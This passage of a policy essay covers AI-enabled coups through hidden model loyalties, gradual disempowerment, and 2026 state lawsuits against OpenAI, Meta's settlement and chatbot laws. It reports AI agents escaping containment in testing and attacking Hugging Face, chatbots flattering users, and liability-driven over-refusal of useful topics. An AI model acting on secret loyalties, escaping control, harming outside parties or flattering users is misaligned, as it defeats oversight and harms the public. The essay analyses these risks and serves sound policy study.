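This is good evidence against the claim that people can only worry about so much. But it only covers what people say after reading a few headlines, and months of front-page stories about rogue agents might affect them differently. Warnings of extinction may also be a poor distraction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

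Experiments on the public can't settle what happens in a legislature, where a committee that spends its spring on superintelligence has less time for chatbots and teenagers. Brookings relies on this version of the claim, but the events of autumn 2026 don't support it, at least for state governments. Alarm about runaway AI surged in September, and the wave of state complaints against OpenAI in October covered injured users as well as rogue agents. One season is a small sample, though, and the incidents may have made officials more willing to sue over everything.

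Regulatory capture is a more serious worry, because it doesn't depend on what the public thinks. If safety rules required tests that only the richest companies could afford, they would protect those companies from competition even if the danger were real. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this accusation in response to Anthropic's proposals for mandatory testing. Rules that apply only above a high threshold of capability would reduce the problem by sparing smaller competitors.

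### When concentrated power is itself the catastrophe

Some researchers reject the choice between the two dangers because they think concentrated power could end in permanent disaster. They also explain why elections, courts and a free press might fail to correct the damage, which Derek Levine and Joseph Jones do not explain.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and coups have failed when enough of them refused. AI that could do their work would remove this check. A head of state might openly replace people with AI systems loyal to one person. A developer might build hidden loyalties into a model that the army later adopts. A small group might also keep the best systems for strategy and hacking to itself.

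Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions are a faint early example of loyalty to an owner, but they are far from helping him take over a government. A model with a secret loyalty would not display such searches. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want outside audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the most dangerous capabilities among several institutions. Better alignment alone would not prevent a coup, because a model that reliably obeys its operator would also obey an operator who wanted to seize power.

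In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control without anyone seizing power or any AI rebelling. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. Each organization would have reason to replace its staff with machines, because one that kept slower human workers would lose to competitors that didn't. As people lost economic importance, they would also lose the political influence needed to reverse the process.

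The companies' owners are also at risk in this account. Executives who kept overruling their AI systems might lose to competitors who did not, so a few companies could gain control at first and later lose it to no one in particular. The account's weak point is its assumption that people wouldn't notice in time. Voters with honest and capable AI advisers could see the trend coming and pass laws against it while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters could coordinate well enough, especially across borders. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organizations take decades to absorb a new technology, voters will have more time to coordinate.

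The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) comes closest to the subject of the lawsuits. *Two types of AI existential risk* contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, economic disruption and lost trust build up and reinforce one another. Society could survive any one of these, but together they weaken it until it collapses under a shock it would once have absorbed. If chatbots had flattered and misled people for years, for instance, the public might no longer believe official warnings during a major cyberattack.

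Kasirzadeh's theory is hard to test. Most societies have lived with propaganda and distrust, and many have recovered from far worse. Without a measure of how much damage is too much, almost any harm could count as contributing to the end of civilization. Still, the theory explains how harms that look minor individually could matter to the long-term future.

These theories could reverse the ranking again. Suppose that corporate control, besides its 50% chance of distorting public information, has a 1% chance of ending in a permanent catastrophe as bad as loss of control. Its expected harm rises from 0.5 to 10.5, slightly more than the 10 from a 1% chance of losing control. But an advocate who reasons this way can no longer dismiss loss of control as too speculative, because a permanent AI-assisted dictatorship is just as unprecedented as a rogue superintelligence, and predictions of both depend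 on AI becoming far more capable than it is now.

Choosing a remedy also becomes harder, because putting all advanced AI under one government agency might make an escape less likely but would create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Independent inspectors with a legal right to examine training would help with both dangers, since they could look for hidden loyalties and for agents that ignore boundaries.

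## State lawsuits and chatbot laws: what they could change

In the United States, state attorneys general have been the first to try to force changes on chatbot companies, using consumer-protection laws much older than chatbots. Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own laws. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, followed by eight more states on 14 October and California in November.

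### Florida's case

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier makes ten claims against OpenAI in his *Complaint* (2026), and almost all of them also name Sam Altman. Four are based on the state's law against deceptive and unfair business practices. The rest are negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance, which means harm to the health or safety of the whole community. No court has tested these allegations.

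The main legal theory is deception. OpenAI has told parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and Altman has promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Uthmeier alleges that the company knew ChatGPT often gave false or dangerous information. He cites the deaths of Adam Raine and Sam Nelson and the shooting at Florida State University. He also complains that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm or managing someone's health never mention that it can be wrong.

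Under Florida law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment. Uthmeier therefore has to prove that what OpenAI told the public was misleading. He doesn't have to prove that Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had been safer, which is the hardest part of the Raines' own case. The deaths are evidence that the product was less safe than advertised. Similarly, a carmaker that falsely claims to have crash-tested a model deceives its buyers whether or not they crash.

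A medical study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, which Uthmeier cites, shows how much easier it is to find evidence that a company misled people than that its chatbot harmed them. According to Uthmeier, people who used AI to diagnose themselves were wrong as often as people who didn't. That is quite good evidence that a company misleads people when it promotes a chatbot for managing their health, but it is not evidence that chatbots make anyone sicker.

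The theory also avoids most of the usual defences. Florida's statute covers "any good or service", so it doesn't matter whether ChatGPT is a good or a service. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and Section 230 does not cover a company's statements about its own product.

OpenAI still has reasonable defenses. "Safe" is a vague word, and courts usually let sellers boast in general terms. ChatGPT also tells users that it can make mistakes, and such warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's libel suit. Florida will do better with OpenAI's more specific claims and with evidence of what the company knew. If discovery shows that OpenAI knew how much less reliable GPT-4o was in longer conversations while it was reassuring parents, the reassurance will look much worse.

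Uthmeier also claims that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language is itself deceptive. This claim concerns what the chatbot writes rather than how OpenAI advertises it, so the free-speech defence would apply again.

The penalty is up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The total depends mostly on how the court counts violations. It could count one misleading advertisement as a single violation, or as one violation for every Floridian who relied on it.

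Uthmeier also wants damages for negligence and defective design, which require him to prove that ChatGPT caused real injuries. For the nuisance claim he must show harm to public health, but hardly anyone has the data to say whether chatbots have changed the rate of suicide or psychosis. He also calls ChatGPT a product in the strict-liability claims and an online service in the claim about children's data, a contradiction OpenAI could use in its defense.

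That claim relies on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). COPPA requires an online service to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or its operator has "actual knowledge" of the child's age. Uthmeier estimates that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, and he infers OpenAI's knowledge from widespread reports that preteens use chatbots. That inference is open to dispute, because knowing that some users are children is different from knowing which ones. He sues under Florida law, arguing that violating COPPA is an unfair practice, and disclaims all federal claims, presumably to keep the case in state court.

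Uthmeier's weakest allegation is that ChatGPT causes "cognitive decline". The classroom experiments do not show that, and the four-week MIT trial, which he also cites, can't establish that heavy use makes people lonelier. Part of his case could still succeed under the deception theory, because a company that markets a study aid may have a duty to mention that the product can reduce what students learn, even if it doesn't harm their brains.

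### The eight suits of October 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints, which the states prepared with the same lawyers. All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

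Like Florida, they mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. They describe a façade of safety that included the company's nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and app age ratings of 12+ and 13+. They also allege that OpenAI made its models flatter users and imitate human emotion so that people would depend on them.

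The suits combine complaints that usually come from different critics. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, gave bad medical and tax advice, weakened critical thinking and collected children's data. Montana adds a claim under its privacy law. The states also cite agents that committed computer crimes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested those agents. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states want courts to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values.

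People who make the corporate-control argument treat harm by companies and loss of control over AI as competing concerns, but the attorneys general blame OpenAI for both. A deception claim is weaker for the agents than for the chatbot, though. A parent choosing a homework aid has probably never read OpenAI's assurances about its test environments, and Hugging Face, which the agents harmed, was not a customer OpenAI had misled.

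California's suit deals with this more directly. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concentrates on the containment incidents and relies on public nuisance as well as the state's unfair-competition law. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported the suit on 16 November.

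AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, supports Bonta's approach. It bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a California court, an agent's escape is therefore evidence about how careful its maker was.

OpenAI answered the eight states by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for different ages, and said no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards, but Common Sense Media still rated it an unacceptable risk in October. New protections weaken the case for a court order, though they don't make earlier statements true. OpenAI also asked for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The request is fair if its competitors' chatbots behave the same way. Meta had made a similar request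 in August.

### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

The states are repeating a strategy that worked against social media. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) connects the October suits to the states' settlement with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta had lost two trials that spring, and the difference between them explains why attorneys general like deception claims.

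In Los Angeles, a young woman known as Kaley said that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and caused her anxiety and depression. She had to prove that the companies had injured her in particular, and they argued that other things had caused her problems. On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent by ten votes to two and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) notes that social media addiction has no agreed definition.

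New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public and endangering children. According to the state's Department of Justice, the case rested on Meta's design choices and statements rather than on what users posted. The state did not need to show what had made any one child ill. On 24 March, the jury imposed $375 million in penalties, more than 60 times Kaley's award. Florida's maximum is $10,000 per violation, so a penalty of that size there would require 37,500 violations.

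The second phase of the New Mexico trial, which a judge decided without a jury, was about public nuisance (New Mexico's First Judicial District Court (2026)). On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm. PBS reports that he also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots, and warnings on its platforms. These measures apply only in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing them.

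Later that month, Meta faced four states in a federal trial in Oakland. The states said penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta settled in the second week.

| Outcome | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, March 2026 | $6 million from Meta and YouTube | Both have appealed |
| New Mexico jury, March 2026 | $375 million | Meta said it would appeal |
| New Mexico judge, August 2026 | $567 million | Meta said it would appeal |
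| Settlement with 47 states, Washington DC and four territories, August 2026 | $12 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion | Agreed, with no admission of wrongdoing |
| Separate settlement with Texas | Over $1 billion | Agreed |

In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial and ruled that Section 230 did not bar Kaley's claims, according to Mealey's *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July, Fortune (2026) reports. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks they have strong grounds, so the legal theory behind the verdicts could still fail. The settlement doesn't depend on those appeals. A federal judge has approved it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

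The settlement requires Meta to estimate every user's age within a year. Teenagers can use only messaging on Facebook and Instagram between midnight and 6 a.m., and are limited to two hours a day across both apps. Meta must hide their like counts by default, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed that isn't personalised. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that an independent auditor will check compliance, with access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. Meta doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it must write a plan to correct any serious weakness. Critics quoted in the article object that infinite scroll remains and that the states will probably have to keep the audits confidential.

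### Why a chatbot is not a feed

Section 230 limits Meta's liability for posts written by other people, so plaintiffs suing the company had to target features such as endless scrolling. A chatbot's answers come from the company's own model, so states can challenge them directly, which makes chatbot cases easier in this respect.

Remedies are harder to design for chatbots than for social media. Meta can switch off notifications at night without altering any posts, but OpenAI can't make ChatGPT less sycophantic without changing what it tells people. A court that ordered this change would be regulating words, so the First Amendment objection would be much stronger. Age checks, time limits and break reminders are easier to apply to chatbots, though a two-hour limit that makes sense for scrolling might stop a student halfway through an essay.

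Users can also leave a chatbot more easily than a social network. A teenager who quits Instagram loses contact with friends, but one who reaches ChatGPT's limit can open another chatbot or run a free model that has no limits. Rules that bind only OpenAI could send its most troubled users to less careful competitors.

Evidence about chatbots is also harder to collect. Investigators can open test accounts on Instagram and see roughly what children see, but many chatbot failures happen only after hundreds of private messages, so a state may need transcripts that users never agreed to share.

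### Laws written for chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

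The law is modest. If Adam Raine spread his daily use over several sessions, he might never have seen a three-hour reminder, and OpenAI says ChatGPT already referred him to help many times. The duty to prevent harmful content would have helped him more, but its effect depends on what counts as an adequate procedure. The strictest rules apply only to users the company knows are minors, which gives it a reason not to find out users' ages. OpenAI could also dispute whether a general assistant is a companion, though ChatGPT's memory makes that argument harder.

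SB 243 should at least produce some data, because companies must report every year, starting in July 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued. Referrals are a poor measure of harm, but outsiders have had almost no figures except OpenAI's voluntary estimates.

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and on the same day vetoed a stricter bill, which would have barred minors from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage things like self-harm. He feared it would amount to a ban on teenagers using companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required crisis procedures and regular reminders that the companion is not human. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy by AI.

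Other bills have failed. In Kansas, SB 405 would have made it illegal to train a chatbot to simulate a human relationship or form emotional bonds, which would have outlawed companion chatbots. Kelley Drye's *State AGs and Consumer Protection* reports that the bill got no further than a committee hearing in February 2026. Kansas sued OpenAI eight months later under its existing consumer law.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would define AI systems as products. That would settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, a central dispute in the private lawsuits. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive or unreasonably limit their liability, and states could keep stronger laws.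 Families would still have to prove causation, and no statute can remove a First Amendment defence. Senators introduced a separate bill in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill by early December 2026.

### Attempts to override state laws

AI companies would rather follow one national rule than fifty state ones, and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. When the proposal was revived in November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

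A president can't cancel a state statute by order. That takes an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Congress does not appear to have enacted a general override by early December 2026. SB 243 has some protection even in Trump's plan because much of the statute is about children, though its rules for adults could be at risk.

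The suits against OpenAI are safer still because they rely on old deception laws that apply to every seller. The privacy group EPIC argues that "No law has an AI exemption". To stop these cases, Congress would have to give AI companies a special right to mislead their customers, or pass an override broad enough to have that effect. In a letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, state attorneys general (2026) named consumer-protection law among the statutes the company might have broken.

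### What each remedy does to the companies' power

If the states win everything they ask for, chatbots could become much safer while companies keep just as much control over what people are told.

A large enough penalty gives a company a reason to make its chatbot less dangerous, but the company still chooses how. The $12 billion guaranteed in Meta's settlement comes to $1.2 billion a year, and a law scholar in Fortune (2026) compares the settlement to a 1% tax. In New Mexico, the judge refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land (2026), so Meta still decides what appears in people's feeds even after $942 million in penalties and payments.

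Warnings also leave a company's power alone, and they did little to protect people in the experiments with e-books and writing assistants.

Some protections can increase a company's power, because to keep children out it has to learn about all its users. EFF (2026), the digital-rights group that also criticised the *Garcia* ruling, objects that Meta's settlement makes the company collect and analyse more information about teenagers. Meta must also monitor the behaviour of accounts it has classed as adult, in case some belong to teenagers. It may wrongly class no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, but there is no limit on how many adults it may class as teenagers. An easy way to meet the target is therefore to class more adults as teenagers, and those adults must then appeal.

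The settlement requires Meta to delete most data it collects only to check ages, but sets no firm deadline. A chatbot company that estimated age from conversations would need software to examine more sensitive material, such as what people confide about their health and relationships. Monitoring conversations for threats raises the same privacy problem for users of every age.

If a court punishes harmful answers but never unhelpful ones, a company will refuse more often, and its staff will decide which subjects hundreds of millions of people can discuss with its chatbot. The public loses almost nothing when a chatbot refuses to describe suicide methods, but refusing to talk about drugs, abortion or extremist politics would keep useful information from people who need it. Nobody could easily tell whether the company was being cautious or making a political choice.

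State officials gain influence as well. EFF warns that the settlement lets attorneys general enforce Meta's rules on age-inappropriate content for ten years, and that one of them could use this power to steer teenagers away from information about abortion or sexuality. EFF adds that Meta would have given up its First Amendment defence. A similar deal with OpenAI could give officials a say in its chatbot's answers, a milder version of the state control that already shapes Chinese chatbots.

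A few remedies do reduce a company's power over information. Outside audits are the closest to what states have already obtained. Meta's auditor can see internal data, and an auditor with the same access to a chatbot company could compare versions of a model and check whether a system prompt or a training change had shifted the model's political slant. The audit's terms would have to cover political steering as well as child safety, and the results would have to be public, since users won't know to leave a biased chatbot if only the attorneys general know about the bias.

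Data portability would let users take their chat history and saved memories to a competitor. The longer someone uses a chatbot with memory, the more they lose by switching, and portability would reduce that loss. But a second company would then hold the same secrets, and a profile drawn from earlier chats made some models more sycophantic. California's privacy law already entitles people to a portable copy of their personal data, but the copy is of little use unless competing chatbots can read it.

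Competition rules can stop a company from buying exclusive access to users. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised search barred it from making exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app, among other products. Phone makers can therefore offer a competing chatbot as well. This makes it harder for one company's slant to reach everyone, though it doesn't make any chatbot's answers fairer.

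Florida asks for none of these three remedies. Uthmeier wants penalties, damages, warnings, an end to deceptive practices, and parental consent for children's data. Those requests are natural in a consumer-protection case, where the complaint is that the seller misled the buyer, not that it has too much influence over public opinion.

### Whether liability protects the largest companies

Some critics fear that lawsuits will strengthen the companies they target. A large company can afford lawyers, age checks and safety teams, but a small one may not be able to. As a hypothetical example, suppose every chatbot company needed a $20 million age-checking system. A company with a billion users would pay 2 cents per user, while one with a million users would pay $20 per user. The smaller company might have to close or sell itself to a competitor.

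Meta's settlement lends some support to this fear. Meta owes about $5 billion of the money only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept equivalent rules and comparable payments, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). If a state gives one of those companies better terms for comparable claims, Meta gets the same terms. A new app with five million teenage users could also disrupt the settlement. The states therefore have a financial reason to bring Meta's competitors, including future ones, under rules that Meta negotiated. Tech Brew's *The $1 trillion Meta trial that wasn't* suggests that the deal could give Meta an advantage over its competitors.

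The 1998 tobacco settlement worked similarly. After the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay the states, the states passed laws requiring companies outside the deal to put money into escrow, so they couldn't undercut the companies that were paying.

The reply is that ordinary liability grows with the harm a company does. A chatbot with a billion users will injure more people than an equally dangerous one with a million, and its maker will face more claims. Small companies can also be dangerous. Character Technologies was a start-up, and a start-up's product can injure a child as badly as Google's can. If the law exempted small companies, the riskiest products might move to them, and injured families would find nobody able to pay.

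The objection is therefore stronger against fixed requirements, such as age checks and annual audits, than against damages. Even damages can hurt a small company more, because one large verdict could bankrupt it while OpenAI would survive. Insurance would help, but only if insurers can estimate the risk, and there is still too little evidence on how often chatbots cause harm for them to do that.

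Free models are the hardest case because someone who publishes a model's weights can't watch how people use it, add a crisis referral to every copy, or recall it after a death. If the law treated that person like OpenAI, few people would publish weights, and users would lose one of their main alternatives to the big companies. If the law exempted publishers entirely, a business could avoid responsibility by building a companion chatbot on a free model and blaming the publisher. Legislators could instead put most of the duty on whoever offers the finished chatbot to the public. The AI LEAD Act would partly do this, because a business that substantially modifies a model would take on the developer's liability.
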